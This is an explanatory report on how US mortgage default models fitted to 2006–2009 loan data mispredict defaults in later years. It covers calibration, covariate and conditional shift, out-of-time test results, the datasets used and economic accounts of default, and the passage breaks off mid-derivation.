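# Credit-risk models trained on 2006–2009 mortgage data: how they fail in later conditions and how they are validated

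## What do mortgage credit models predict, and what is unusual about data from 2006 to 2009?

A mortgage default model is a statistical formula that estimates the probability that a borrower will stop paying, based on recorded facts about the loan. Banks, mortgage insurers, investors and regulators in the United States use these models and fit them to records of past loans. A large share of the defaults in those records come from loans made between 2006 and 2009, when house prices fell across the country and unemployment roughly doubled. A model fitted to those years reflects those conditions, and its predictions for later loans can be several times too high or too low.

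### Inputs, outputs and uses

Mortgage credit models predict default, but definitions of default vary. Bhattacharya, Wilson and Soyer (2017) note in *A Bayesian approach to modeling mortgage default and prepayment* that default legally means that ownership of the house passes from the borrower to the lender. Researchers mostly prefer an earlier sign, a borrower falling 90 days behind on payments. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) use a slightly wider definition in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, counting a loan as defaulted if, at any time in its first 24 months, it falls at least 90 days behind, the lender writes it off or starts foreclosure, or the borrower goes through bankruptcy. A loan made in 2004 that first went bad in 2009 therefore counts as a good loan, because the 24 months had already passed.

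The inputs are mostly facts the lender knows when it makes the loan. Freddie Mac's *Single-Family Loan-Level Dataset General User Guide* (2026) defines the usual ones. (Freddie Mac and the larger Fannie Mae are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee the securities built from them.) The credit score, usually a FICO score, runs from 300 to 850 and summarises how the borrower has handled past debts. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the loan divided by the value of the home, which for a purchase is the lower of the sale price and the appraisal. The debt-to-income ratio (DTI) is the borrower's total monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, divided by monthly income. Other inputs are whether the interest rate is fixed or adjustable, whether the borrower will live in the home or rent it out, and who bears the loss if the loan fails. The loss may fall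 on the lender alone, a private mortgage insurer, the Department of Veterans Affairs, or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a federal agency whose borrowers typically make very small down payments and have lower credit scores.

The output is a probability of default, or PD. A lender can feed it into software that approves or rejects the application and sets the interest rate. The same number, summed over a portfolio, goes into the reserves a bank sets aside for expected losses and into the capital it must hold against worse ones. The Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models*, which explain how the central bank projects large banks' losses in a hypothetical recession, give the standard arithmetic for most loan types:

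Loss = PD × LGD × EAD

LGD, loss given default, is the share of the balance the lender fails to recover, and EAD, exposure at default, is the balance outstanding when the borrower defaults. A loan with an EAD of $300,000 and an LGD of 35% has an expected loss of $2,100 if the probability of default (PD) is 2%, and $8,400 if it is 8%. Any percentage error in the PD produces the same percentage error in the expected loss.

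### From characteristics to a probability

The workhorse for producing the PD is logistic regression. It adds up the loan's characteristics with a weight on each, then squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

PD = e^z / (1 + e^z), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

The x's are the inputs and the β's are their weights. The modeller chooses the weights that make the observed defaults and non-defaults most likely (maximum likelihood). Each weight acts on the odds of default, PD/(1 − PD), so a feature that doubles the odds raises a PD of 2% to about 3.9% and a PD of 20% to about 33%. Default risk climbs steeply as LTV approaches 100%, so Kiefer and Mayock enter LTV and several other inputs in flexible forms rather than as straight lines. They fit separate models for purchase loans and refinancings.

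Some models also include economic conditions. The Federal Reserve generally makes PD depend on both loan characteristics and the economic conditions in its recession scenario. Kündig and Sigrist (2025), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, start from a hazard model, which applies the logistic formula one year at a time to estimate the probability that a loan that has survived to January will default by December. A hazard model can use inputs that change over the life of the loan, whereas a model fitted at origination can use only facts known at closing.

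Tree-based models replace the weighted sum with decision trees. A decision tree sorts loans through a series of yes-or-no splits (is the score below some cutoff? is the LTV above another?) and bases its prediction on the defaults among the training loans in the same final group. A single tree's predictions are unstable, so modellers combine many trees. In a random forest, which Kiefer and Mayock tested with 2,000 trees, each tree gets its own random draw of loans and a random subset of inputs at each split, and the forest pools the trees' votes. Boosting, the method Kündig and Sigrist use, builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier ones. Trees pick up interactions, such as a low score mattering more when the down payment is small, which the user of a logistic regression has to specify by hand. However, their output can be a less direct measure of probability.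 Because defaults are scarce, Kiefer and Mayock added synthetic ones and trained every tree on 50,000 defaults and 50,000 non-defaults. As a result, the share of trees voting "default" no longer corresponds to a real default rate. They counted a loan as a predicted default when that share passed 70%.

### Calibration, discrimination and the choice of test

Discrimination and calibration are two separate measures of how good a default model is. Discrimination is how well the model ranks risky loans above safe ones. It is commonly measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulted loan has a higher predicted PD than a randomly chosen loan that did not default, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted default rate matches the actual one. Doubling every PD in a portfolio doubles the predicted number of defaults but leaves the ranking,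 and therefore the AUC, unchanged. That doesn't matter to a lender that only wants to turn away the riskiest tenth of applicants, but it does matter to one that is pricing loans or setting reserves.

Kiefer and Mayock care about the level, so they report an expected-versus-actual error:

Error = 100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

The scale is lopsided because underprediction can't go beyond −100%, while overprediction has no upper limit. A model that predicts 1,000 defaults where 500 occur has an error of +100%, and one that predicts 500 where 1,000 occur has an error of −50%, though both are off by a factor of two. A simpler measure, the share of loans classified correctly, is close to useless here. If a tenth of loans default, a model that predicts no defaults is right 90% of the time.

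The choice of test loans also matters. Fitting a logistic regression guarantees zero expected-versus-actual error on the training loans, so good overall calibration on those loans is not evidence that the model works. An out-of-sample test uses loans held back from fitting. But if the modeller picks them at random from the same years, they were exposed to the same house prices and labour market as the training loans, and a model that depends on those conditions will pass. An out-of-time test uses loans from a different period. Kiefer and Mayock fitted a model to each yearly cohort (all loans originated in the same year) from 2004 to 2016 and applied it to every cohort, which gives 169 pairings of training year and test year.

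### Two kinds of shift

Why would a model that passes on held-back loans from 2007 fail on loans from 2015? Statisticians split the possibilities by writing the joint distribution of characteristics x and outcome y as a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(x) is the mix of loans and borrowers, and p(y | x) is the chance of default for a loan with given characteristics.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, lenders may make more FHA loans, while an FHA loan with a given score and LTV remains as risky as before. In conditional shift, also called concept drift, p(y | x) changes. Kiefer and Mayock estimate that in the 2007 cohort, a purchase loan with an LTV above 99% was about 18 percentage points more likely to default than one with an LTV below 60%. In the 2016 cohort, the difference was only 0.9 points.

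The overall default rate can't distinguish a change in the mix of loans from a change in the risk of each loan. Suppose 80% of loans are safe, with a 1% probability of default, and 20% are risky, with a 5% probability. The portfolio's default rate is 1.8%. If lenders move to an even split, the rate rises to 3%. If the mix stays the same and every loan becomes two-thirds riskier, the rate also rises to 3%. A model fitted to the original loans would correctly predict 3% after the change in mix, but would still predict 1.8% after the change in risk.

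The split between covariate shift and conditional shift also depends on which variables the modeller includes in x. If x omits house prices, a housing crash looks like conditional shift, because loans with identical paperwork default more often. Adding the later path of prices turns some of the same crash into covariate shift, because the model then has a term for falling prices and the crash increases the number of loans with falling prices. Kiefer and Mayock built a similar model that includes the actual changes in local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates over the 24 months after origination. They call it a "perfect foresight" model because no lender could have known these changes in advance. It serves as an upper bound on what good economic forecasts could contribute.

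### The crisis cohorts in figures

Kiefer and Mayock's averages for purchase loans show how much the years differ. The house-price and unemployment columns give the change in the borrower's county over the 24 months after origination. The unemployment figure is a relative change in the rate, so +106% means a rate of 5% would have risen to 10.3%.

| Year of origination | Default within 24 months | House prices | Unemployment rate | Average FICO score | Fixed-rate share | FHA share |
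|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.5% | +21% | −16% | 708 | 58% | 7% |
| 2006 | 8.6% | −5% | +27% | 705 | 78% | 10% |
| 2007 | 11.8% | −12% | +106% | 705 | 90% | 11% |
| 2009 | 3.8% | −6% | −3% | 717 | 99% | 48% |
| 2015 | 1.4% | +11% | −16% | 737 | 96% | 27% |

The average credit scores for 2004 and 2007 differ by three points, and adjustable-rate loans, often blamed for the crisis, were less common in 2007. Yet the default rate more than tripled. The big differences between the two years are in what happened to borrowers afterwards, which suggests conditional shift. The table isn't conclusive, though, because averages don't show the tails where most defaults happen, and because it omits two inputs that got worse. Average DTI rose from 27% to 36%, and average LTV from 79% to 83%. The 2004 row is also based on fewer loans, about 307,000 compared with 906,000 for 2007.

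Between 2007 and 2015, credit scores rose by 32 points, FHA loans grew from a tenth of purchase loans to over a quarter, and the economy went from collapse to recovery. The 2015 default rate was less than an eighth of the 2007 rate. The rate for refinancings fell even more, from 12.1% to 0.5%.

A training set that pools loans from 2006 to 2009 combines two quite different mortgage markets. As the 2009 row shows, loans made that year had a default rate close to that of 2004 loans, even though they were made nearer in time to the 2007 loans. The mix of loans differed from both years, since almost half were FHA loans and hardly any had adjustable rates. House prices were still falling after 2009, but unemployment had stopped rising and lenders had tightened their standards.

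### Why modellers still want these years

A default model can be estimated well only from data with enough defaults. Bhattacharya and colleagues fitted theirs to 672,208 Freddie Mac loans made in 1999. By about 2014, 95% of the borrowers had paid off early and only about 1.6% of the loans had ended in default, defined here more narrowly as a foreclosure, a distressed sale or a forced repurchase. The researchers found that this was too few defaults to estimate the default part of the model well, though they had no such problem with the prepayment part.

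Mortgage data from the crisis contain many more defaults than data from quiet years. Multiplying Kiefer and Mayock's loan counts by their default rates gives roughly 494,000 defaults on purchase loans made from 2004 to 2016. About 312,000 of them, or 63%, come from the 2006 to 2009 cohorts, which account for only 36% of the loans. The 2015 cohort contributes fewer than 10,000. In Kündig and Sigrist's sample of 538,942 Freddie Mac mortgages originated from 1999 to 2022, 35,923 defaulted, many of them around 2008.

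These years also contain the only deep national fall in house prices in the loan-level records. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, the purchase cohorts of 2006 to 2010 are the only ones whose borrowers, on average, saw prices fall in their first two years. To estimate how a 20% price drop affects defaults, a modeler has to use this episode or extrapolate from years in which prices mostly rose. Supervisors also have few downturns to draw on. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) would simplify the assumption about how long a defaulted mortgage takes to liquidate, basing it on loans liquidated between 2005 and 2019, a period that includes the crisis. The Federal Reserve left out the pandemic because it judged that payment pauses and foreclosure bans had lengthened the timelines in a way that a future recession was unlikely to repeat.

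### The main datasets and whom they leave out

Most published work on US mortgage default uses one of three sources, and each gives a different picture of the crisis.

Freddie Mac's *Single Family Loan-Level Dataset* is free for research and covers about 55 million mortgages originated from January 1999 to September 2025, with a monthly payment record for each. Most researchers download the Standard file, which holds fixed-rate, fully amortizing loans, whose scheduled payments clear the whole debt by the end of the term. It omits adjustable-rate loans, government-insured loans and loans with unverified paperwork. Freddie Mac put those in a Non-Standard file, which it stopped updating after loans made in June 2021. The Standard file also lacks DTI values for some riskier loans, because Freddie Mac reports DTI as "not available" when it is above 65% and for every loan in HARP, a post-crisis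 programme that let borrowers with little or no equity refinance.

Fannie Mae publishes a similar file, with data through the first quarter of 2026, but filters it more strictly. Besides adjustable-rate, interest-only and government-insured loans, it removes loans with an LTV above 97% and Alt-A loans, a class between prime and subprime that often came with thin documentation. Fannie Mae says it does this to make the data resemble the loans it would buy today. This suits investors pricing new securities but makes the file less useful for studying the crisis, because the only 2006 and 2007 loans left are those that would still have passed under later rules. Fannie Mae's *Historical Loan Performance Exclusion Dataset Overview* (2021) describes a companion file, planned as a one-time release, that restores many of the missing loans acquired from 2000 to September 2020.

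Neither Fannie Mae's nor Freddie Mac's files contain loans that went into private-label securities, which are bonds that investment banks and other private issuers assembled without a government-backed guarantee. Kiefer and Mayock cite figures showing that about 42% of first mortgages made in 2006 went into these securities, while 32% were sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. By 2019 the private-label share was 2%. Private-label loans from the earlier period also fell seriously behind far more often. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates both companies, examined loans made from 2001 to 2008. Its results, reported in National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA releases data on Fannie and Freddie single-family mortgages for 2001-2008*, show that by the end of 2009 roughly 5% of the fixed-rate loans the two companies had acquired had at some point been more than 90 days late, compared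 with about 20% of private-label fixed-rate loans and about 30% of private-label adjustable-rate loans.

McDash, the source of the cohort table, avoids this gap. Its records come from servicers, the firms that collect the monthly payments, so it includes private-label loans, government-insured loans and loans that banks kept on their own books. It now contains more than 225 million first mortgages, according to ICE's *McDash Performance Data*. However, it is a commercial product and holds only the loans of servicers that choose to contribute. Kiefer and Mayock put its coverage at between 37% and 70% of the market since 2004, and they start their study in that year because earlier coverage was thin. They also dropped condominiums, loans with missing fields, and loans that entered the database more than two months after origination, where an early default could have gone unrecorded. Like any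 servicing record, McDash does not record what happened to the household after closing, such as a lost job or drained savings.

Giving extra weight to low scores and high LTVs in the public Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac files would make up for the missing private-label loans only if those loans differed solely in their recorded characteristics. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, found that privately securitized loans performed worse overall than unsecuritized loans with the same recorded characteristics, and that among prime adjustable-rate mortgages they became delinquent at a 30% higher rate. For subprime loans, the baseline estimates showed the opposite. The correction would therefore have the wrong size for some of the missing loans and the wrong sign for others, and the public files would not show which.

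## How wrong are predictions when a model is used outside the period it learned from?

A default model fitted to one year's mortgages can predict more than four times as many defaults as occur among another year's loans, or less than a sixth as many. Both figures come from Kiefer and Mayock's grid of training and test years. They filled in the grid separately for a plain logistic model limited to facts known at closing, the perfect-foresight version, which adds later economic changes, and a random forest with the same inputs as the perfect-foresight version.

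### The plain logistic model

The plain model fitted on 2007 purchase loans overpredicted defaults in every other cohort, by only 12% for loans made in 2008 but by 363% for loans made in 2015. For a $300,000 loan with a loss given default of 35%, the expected loss is about $1,490 at the actual 2015 default rate, but about $6,900 at the average default probability the 2007 model predicted for that cohort. A model fitted on 2015 loans underpredicted defaults in the 2007 cohort by more than 84%.

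Errors were often larger for refinancings. The worst overprediction for 2015 refinancings was 858%, but only 0.5% of those loans defaulted, so even a small absolute error is a large percentage error.

Prediction error depends more on how much conditions changed than on the number of years between training and test. The model fitted on 2006 purchase loans underpredicted 2007 defaults by 37%, and the equivalent refinancing model by more than 52%. Predictions from the model fitted on 2012 purchase loans stayed between 5% too high and 20% too low for every cohort from 2013 to 2016, when default rates barely changed.

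A crude benchmark for judging these errors is to assume that new loans will default at the same rate as the training cohort, whatever their characteristics. The benchmark errors below follow from the default rates in Kiefer and Mayock's data.

| Training cohort | Test cohort | Error if the old default rate is reused | Error of the plain logistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | −27% | −37% |
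| 2007 | 2006 | +37% | +47% |
| 2007 | 2008 | +40% | +12% |
| 2007 | 2015 | +730% | +363% |
| 2015 | 2007 | −88% | −84% |

The model was useful for predictions between 2007 and 2008 because the mix of loans changed a lot and the model adjusted for it. For predictions between 2006 and 2007, in either direction, it did worse than the crude benchmark. The 2007 loans had slightly safer recorded characteristics than the 2006 loans. A likely reason is that adjustable-rate loans, which had roughly three times the odds of default of similar fixed-rate loans, fell from 22% of purchases to 10%. The 2006 model therefore predicted that the default rate would fall from 8.6% to about 7.4% in 2007, but it rose to 11.8%. The changes in loan mix that the model could measure explain none of that rise.

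A lender could have used only 55 of the 156 pairings with different training and test years. Half of the 156 use later loans to predict earlier ones. Some of the rest leave too little time, because a lender has to wait 24 months to learn which loans defaulted. It could not finish a model of 2007 loans until the end of 2009, so the first full year of loans it could score would be 2010. A lender therefore could not have achieved the 2007 model's 12% error for 2008 loans, but it could have made the 363% error for 2015 loans if it had kept using that model without correction.

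### What perfect foresight fixed and what it left

Supplying the true path of prices, unemployment and interest rates removed only some of the plain model's error. The 2006 model's underprediction of 2007 defaults shrank from 37% to 12% for purchase loans and from 52% to 32% for refinancings, so a lack of information about the economy was probably not the only reason the model failed.

The next table gives the lowest and highest errors for purchase loans across all 13 training years. The ranges include each logistic model's zero error on its own training cohort.

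| Test cohort | Actual default rate | Plain logistic | Perfect-foresight logistic | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.1% | −76% to +168% | −74% to +17% | −52% to +152% |
| 2007 | 11.8% | −85% to 0% | −90% to 0% | −96% to +55% |
| 2009 | 3.8% | −46% to +119% | −26% to +117% | −92% to +23% |
| 2012 | 2.1% | −40% to +225% | −39% to +98% | −96% to +455% |
| 2015 | 1.4% | 0% to +363% | −3% to +136% | −98% to +156% |
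| 2016 | 1.8% | −28% to +263% | −37% to +86% | −99% to +159% |

Foresight helped most with overprediction in good years, often cutting the worst error by more than half. For 2009 loans it barely changed the worst overprediction, and for 2010 loans it raised it slightly, from 148% to 157%. House prices were still falling for those borrowers, yet far fewer of them defaulted than in 2007, so information about prices alone would lead to predictions that were too high.

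For the 2007 cohort, the worst underprediction also grew, from 85% to 90%. The regression weights in the paper's appendix show how accurate information can make a forecast worse. In the model fitted on 2007 loans, a doubling of local unemployment raises a borrower's odds of default by about 16%. In the model fitted on 2016 loans, the same doubling lowers the odds by about 63%. Unemployment fell by an average of 19% for the 2016 borrowers, so the data contained few cases of rising unemployment, and the model's weight on unemployment probably reflects other differences between counties. An accurate forecast of the 2008 recession would therefore make such a model predict fewer defaults.

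The weight on house prices at least kept the same sign in every year, so falling prices always raised the predicted risk, but its size varied. A 20% fall in prices multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2 under the 2007 weights and by about 1.3 under the 2011 weights.

Errors also remained large when both years fell outside the crash. With perfect foresight, the model fitted on 2005 loans overpredicted 2015 defaults by 109% for purchases and 86% for refinancings, and the model fitted on 2009 loans overpredicted them by 42% and 52%. The subprime boom's private-label securitization had largely collapsed by 2009, so it can't be the only reason the models go wrong.

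### A model of boom loans that missed the crash

Models trained on calmer years can predict too few defaults in a crisis. Before 2008, this error was more expensive than the overprediction that most of this report covers. *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (An, Deng and colleagues, 2012) fitted default models to subprime loans made in 2003 and applied them to subprime loans made in 2006. The models predicted over 40% fewer defaults than occurred, even with actual house prices as inputs.

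A bad forecast of house prices and unstable model weights both made the underprediction worse, but the unstable weights had the larger effect. This fits the perfect-foresight results, which showed that a lender in 2006 with a flawless house-price forecast would still have expected far too few defaults from these models. The three-year gap is realistic, unlike many pairings in the larger grid.

The study covered a narrow group of loans, which Kiefer and Mayock describe as fixed-rate subprime mortgages in private-label securities. Rajan, Seru and Vig, whose results Kiefer and Mayock also summarise, likewise found that a model fitted on private-label loans from 1997 to 2000 consistently underpredicted defaults from 2001 onwards. They blamed securitization, which in their view led lenders to collect less of the borrower information that isn't recorded in data files. That may well explain part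 of the subprime result, but the post-2008 prediction errors that Kiefer and Mayock report need another explanation.

### How much of the improvement came from safer loans?

The default rate on purchase loans fell from 11.8% in the 2007 cohort to 1.4% in the 2015 cohort. Part of the drop came from a shift towards safer loans (covariate shift), and the rest came from lower default rates among loans with the same observed characteristics (conditional shift).

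The 2007 model gives a way to separate the two. Its 363% overprediction means that it predicted 4.63 times the actual number of defaults, or a default rate of 1.42% × 4.63 ≈ 6.6%. That is roughly the rate the 2015 loans would have had if each kind of loan had been as risky as in 2007. The drop therefore splits as follows:

11.8 − 1.4 = (11.8 − 6.6) + (6.6 − 1.4) = 5.2 + 5.2

The first bracket is the effect of the safer mix and the second is conditional shift, so each accounts for about half.

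The equal split depends on using the 2007 model to measure the effect of the loan mix. The 2015 model, applied to the 2007 loans, predicts a default rate of less than 1.9%. By this measure, the riskier mix of 2007 would have added less than half a percentage point to the 2015 default rate, and conditional shift accounts for nearly all of the 10.4-point drop. Both calculations are legitimate. They differ because a low score or a small down payment added many percentage points of risk in 2007 but very few in 2015, so removing the riskiest loans prevented far more defaults under 2007 conditions than it would have under 2015 conditions. Averaging the two results, a common compromise, attributes a little over a quarter of the drop to the mix.

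The split also depends on the scale. Under the 2007 model, the mix accounts for a 1.9-fold fall in the odds of default and conditional shift for a 4.9-fold fall. These factors add on the log-odds scale, where the mix accounts for only 29% of the improvement. A lender would use percentage points to estimate the number of defaults avoided, and a modeller would use log-odds to decide how far to move a logistic model's output.

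All four versions of the calculation attribute about half or more of the improvement to conditional shift. None of them can detect changes in borrowers that the data do not record. If lenders in 2015 also checked incomes more carefully, the calculation would count the benefit as conditional shift, because a 2015 loan would be less risky than an earlier loan with the same recorded characteristics.

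### Did the effects of credit score and LTV really change?

Kiefer and Mayock call the relationships between default and these two inputs "wildly unstable". They base this on average marginal effects, the number of percentage points a characteristic adds to the probability of default, averaged over all loans in the training cohort. They attribute the instability to changes in how a loan's features at closing relate to later events such as negative equity.

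Marginal effects in percentage points exaggerate the change, however. In a logistic model, the effect of a small change in an input is approximately:

Marginal effect ≈ β × PD × (1 − PD)

Even if the weight β stays the same, the marginal effect shrinks when defaults become rare. PD × (1 − PD) is about 0.104 at the 2007 default rate and 0.018 at the 2016 rate, so the marginal effect would be almost six times smaller in 2016.

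The log-odds coefficients in the paper's appendix show whether the weights themselves changed. The table below converts them into odds multiples for purchase loans. The LTV columns compare loans above 99% with loans at or below 60%. The score columns compare borrowers with FICO scores from 650 to 700 with those from 750 to 800, and both groups have plenty of loans in every cohort.

| Cohort | High LTV: added points | High LTV: odds multiple | Lower score: added points | Lower score: odds multiple |
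|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 2007 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 4.4 |
| 2009 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 2012 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| 2015 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 2016 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The effect of credit score was much steadier when measured by odds ratios than by marginal effects. Between 2007 and 2016, the gap in default probability between the two score groups shrank from 12.8 percentage points to 2.6, but the odds ratio was 4.4 in both years. Across all 13 cohorts, the ratio stayed between 4.4 and 7.7.

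The weight on loan-to-value ratio (LTV), by contrast, shrank. In 2004, a loan with an LTV above 99% had 11 times the odds of default of an otherwise similar low-LTV loan, but in 2016 it had less than twice the odds. Together with rarer defaults, this cut the marginal effect of LTV about twentyfold after 2007.

Some of the fall in the LTV weight may come from how the regression divides risk between overlapping inputs. FHA loans tend to have high LTVs, and the FHA weight rose as the LTV weight fell. Other inputs being equal, an FHA loan had slightly lower odds of default than a conventional loan without mortgage insurance in 2007, but three times the odds in 2015. When the two weights are combined, an FHA loan with an LTV between 95% and 99% had about 6.3 times the odds of an uninsured conventional loan with an LTV at or below 60% in both years. That multiple fell to 2.8 in 2016, and the corresponding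 multiple for conventional loans with private mortgage insurance had already fallen from about 10 to 3 by 2015. The risk of high-LTV lending therefore did change, but the LTV weight alone is a poor measure of how much.

### Why the random forest result is hard to interpret

Kiefer and Mayock included a random forest to check whether the logistic model's rigid form was causing its errors. The forest usually predicted later defaults less accurately than the perfect-foresight logistic model, sometimes by a wide margin.

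The direction of the errors suggests that something besides the economy contributed to them. The forest trained on 2007 purchase loans, the worst cohort in the data, predicted 543 defaults in the 2015 cohort, 94% fewer than the 9,619 that occurred. The plain logistic model predicted 363% too many for the same pair of years.

Much of the forest's error probably comes from the counting method. Kiefer and Mayock added up predicted probabilities for the logistic models, but for the forest they counted the loans that passed the 70% voting cutoff. In a portfolio of 1,000 identical loans, each with a 10% chance of default, adding the probabilities gives the correct total of 100 defaults, while a yes-or-no rule must give either 0 or 1,000, however good the underlying model is.

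The average error depends heavily on the cutoff. In the appendix, Kiefer and Mayock trained a forest on 2004 loans and calculated its average error over all 13 cohorts at different cutoffs. For purchase loans, it was +617% at a cutoff of 50%, +227% at 60%, +34% at 70% and −40% at 80%. They chose 70%, although the average error for refinancings was still +301% at that cutoff. Their choice relied on outcomes through the 2016 cohort, which a lender with only 2004 data would not have had.

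The synthetic defaults that Kiefer and Mayock added to the training data also distort the predicted level of defaults. They report that accuracy was generally worse when they trained on the original, unbalanced loans. But counting yes-or-no classifications has the same flaw whatever the training data, so this comparison is inconclusive.

The paper's claim that the forest deteriorates faster over short gaps relies on a comparison of two different tasks. The logistic model was trained on 2015 loans and tested on 2016 loans, while the forest was trained on 2016 loans and tested on 2015 loans. The text also gives the logistic model's error for purchase loans as −53%, which is outside the range of −37% to +86% that the paper's results table gives for 2016.

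The experiment shows that using a flexible algorithm does not guarantee accurate predictions when conditions change. To test whether forests are inherently worse than logistic regression at handling such changes, Kiefer and Mayock would have had to convert the forest's votes into calibrated probabilities and compare both methods on the same pairs of years.

### Does the ranking survive when the probabilities are wrong?

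A lender that only screens out its riskiest applicants can tolerate errors this large if the model still ranks applicants correctly by risk. Kiefer and Mayock did not test whether it does.

Whether the model still ranks loans correctly depends on how the risks change. The table shows four invented loans in a model with two inputs, LTV and credit score. In the crisis, a loan with a low LTV and a good score has log-odds of default of −4. A high LTV adds 2, and a low score adds 1.5. The table gives the resulting probabilities of default and two possible later scenarios.

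| Loan | Crisis | Later, after an equal shift | Later, after an unequal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low LTV, good score | 1.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| B: low LTV, low score | 7.6% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| C: high LTV, good score | 11.9% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| D: high LTV, low score | 37.8% | 11.9% | 9.1% |

In the equal shift, every loan's log-odds fall by 1.5. The crisis model severely overpredicts defaults, but the order is still A, B, C, D. In the unequal shift, every loan's log-odds fall by 0.5 and the added effect of a high LTV shrinks from 2 to 0.7, while the effect of a low score stays the same. Loan B is now riskier than loan C, but the crisis model still ranks C as riskier. In a portfolio with equal numbers of the four loans, its ranking would have an AUC of about 0.66, compared with 0.70 for the correct order.

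Something similar happens when Kiefer and Mayock's real weights are used to compare two loans. The first is privately insured, with an LTV of 95% to 99% and a score of 750 to 800. The second is an uninsured conventional loan with an LTV of 60% or less and a score of 650 to 700. With everything else equal, the high-LTV loan had about 2.3 times the odds of default under the 2007 weights, but the low-score loan had about 2.2 times the odds under the 2015 weights. A lender ranking 2015 applicants with the 2007 model would therefore have put these two borrowers in the wrong order. How much this would lower the AUC for a whole cohort depends on how many such pairs it contains, which we can't work out from the coefficients alone.

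The ranking of borrowers by risk is steadier in credit-bureau data. Albanesi and Vamossy (2021), in *Predicting Consumer Default*, used records on a million US households from 2004 to 2015 to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. Their model averages the predictions of a neural network and a set of boosted trees. They compared it with VantageScore 3, a conventional credit score.

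The paper reports ranking ability as a Gini coefficient, which converts to AUC by adding one and dividing by two. From 2006 to 2013, the credit score's AUC stayed between 0.895 and 0.907, and the model's stayed between 0.926 and 0.930. The credit score's AUC declined slightly, mostly after the crisis. The paper's introduction gives the credit score's AUC as about 82%, but that figure is close to the Gini coefficient in the results.

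These figures are better than they would be for new loans because they include borrowers already in default, who are easy to rank because 93% of them remain in default over the next two years. Among borrowers with no current delinquency, AUC was lower but still stable, ranging from 0.839 to 0.847 for the credit score and from 0.859 to 0.869 for the model. The model's lowest value came in 2009.

Albanesi and Vamossy kept replacing their model, so the stability of its ranking doesn't show that an old model keeps working. An earlier version of the study, also titled *Predicting Consumer Default* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2019), explains that most of the analysis trained a model on one quarter and tested it on data from eight quarters later. Each of these tests therefore used a model based on fairly recent borrowers, and none applied a 2007 model to 2015 data. The credit score is closer to a test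 of a fixed formula because they used the same version throughout, but it is a true out-of-time test only for years that its developers did not use to build it.

The 2019 version also cites earlier work by Albanesi, De Giorgi and Nosal, who found a marked rise in mortgage delinquencies and foreclosures among borrowers with high credit scores during the housing crisis. An equal increase in every borrower's log-odds of default can produce this pattern without changing how borrowers rank by risk, because it raises default rates most, in relative terms, among the safest borrowers. For example, adding 1.5 to the log-odds raises a 1% probability of default to 4.3%, more than four times as high, and a 40% probability to 75%, less than twice as high.

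The bureau results also fit the stable credit-score weights in Kiefer and Mayock's regressions, since the bureau model and credit scores both depend mainly on how borrowers have handled past debts. The results are less reassuring about mortgage models that rely on LTV, because Albanesi and Vamossy had no data on borrowers' assets, including home values. Their model therefore could not use LTV, and changes in LTV's weight could not disrupt its ranking of borrowers.

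## Why does the same loan carry a different risk in different years?

The average subprime loan made in 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of subprime loans made in 2004, according to *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008). Lenders had loosened their standards in between, mainly by accepting smaller down payments, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. When the researchers gave a typical subprime loan the worst combination of recorded features they considered, they still predicted a default rate only about half the actual rate for such loans.

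The facts on a loan application are indirect signs of whether a borrower will later have trouble repaying. How well they predict this depends on how house prices change after the loan is made, how carefully the lender checked the borrower, and who was applying for mortgages at the time.

### Two accounts of default

A borrower who can't afford the payments, but whose home is worth more than the loan, can sell the house, repay the lender and keep the difference instead of defaulting. A borrower with negative equity would need extra cash to repay the lender after a sale. The two leading accounts of mortgage default both start from negative equity, but they differ on whether it is enough on its own to cause default.

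In the strategic account it is enough, and the borrower stops paying because the home is worth less than the debt. In the double-trigger account, the borrower must also suffer a liquidity shock, such as a lost job or a large medical bill, that makes the payments hard to meet. Kiefer and Mayock define the event that triggers default in each account:

Strategic: Event = NegativeEquity

Double trigger: Event = NegativeEquity × LiquidityShock

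Each term equals 1 if its event happens in the period after origination and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only when both events happen.

In practice the threshold is above zero equity, because selling a home costs money (the broker's commission alone is usually 6% of the price). In Massachusetts property records, Gerardi and colleagues found that the risk of foreclosure fell steeply as equity rose to about 25% of the original mortgage, and changed much less after that.

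### Why the weight on LTV can't stay fixed

A default model uses the LTV at origination as a stand-in for whether the borrower will have negative equity two years later, which the lender doesn't know at closing. Kiefer and Mayock use a simple linear model to show that the weight on such a stand-in changes from cohort to cohort even if the true cause of default stays the same.

The first equation describes the true cause. D is 1 if the loan defaults and 0 if it doesn't:

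D = β₀ + β₁ Event + ε

Here β₀ is the default rate among loans with no trigger event, β₁ is the extra risk when the event happens, and ε is everything else. Both β's are the same in every year.

The second equation links the event to LTV for loans made in year s:

Event = δ₀ₛ + δ₁ₛ LTV + νₛ

The slope δ₁ₛ is how much each extra point of LTV adds to the chance of a trigger event, and νₛ is the part that LTV can't predict. The slope depends on what happens to house prices after year s. If every home gains value, hardly anyone has negative equity, whatever their LTV, and δ₁ₛ is close to zero. If prices fall, borrowers with small down payments are the first to have negative equity, and δ₁ₛ is large.

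Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

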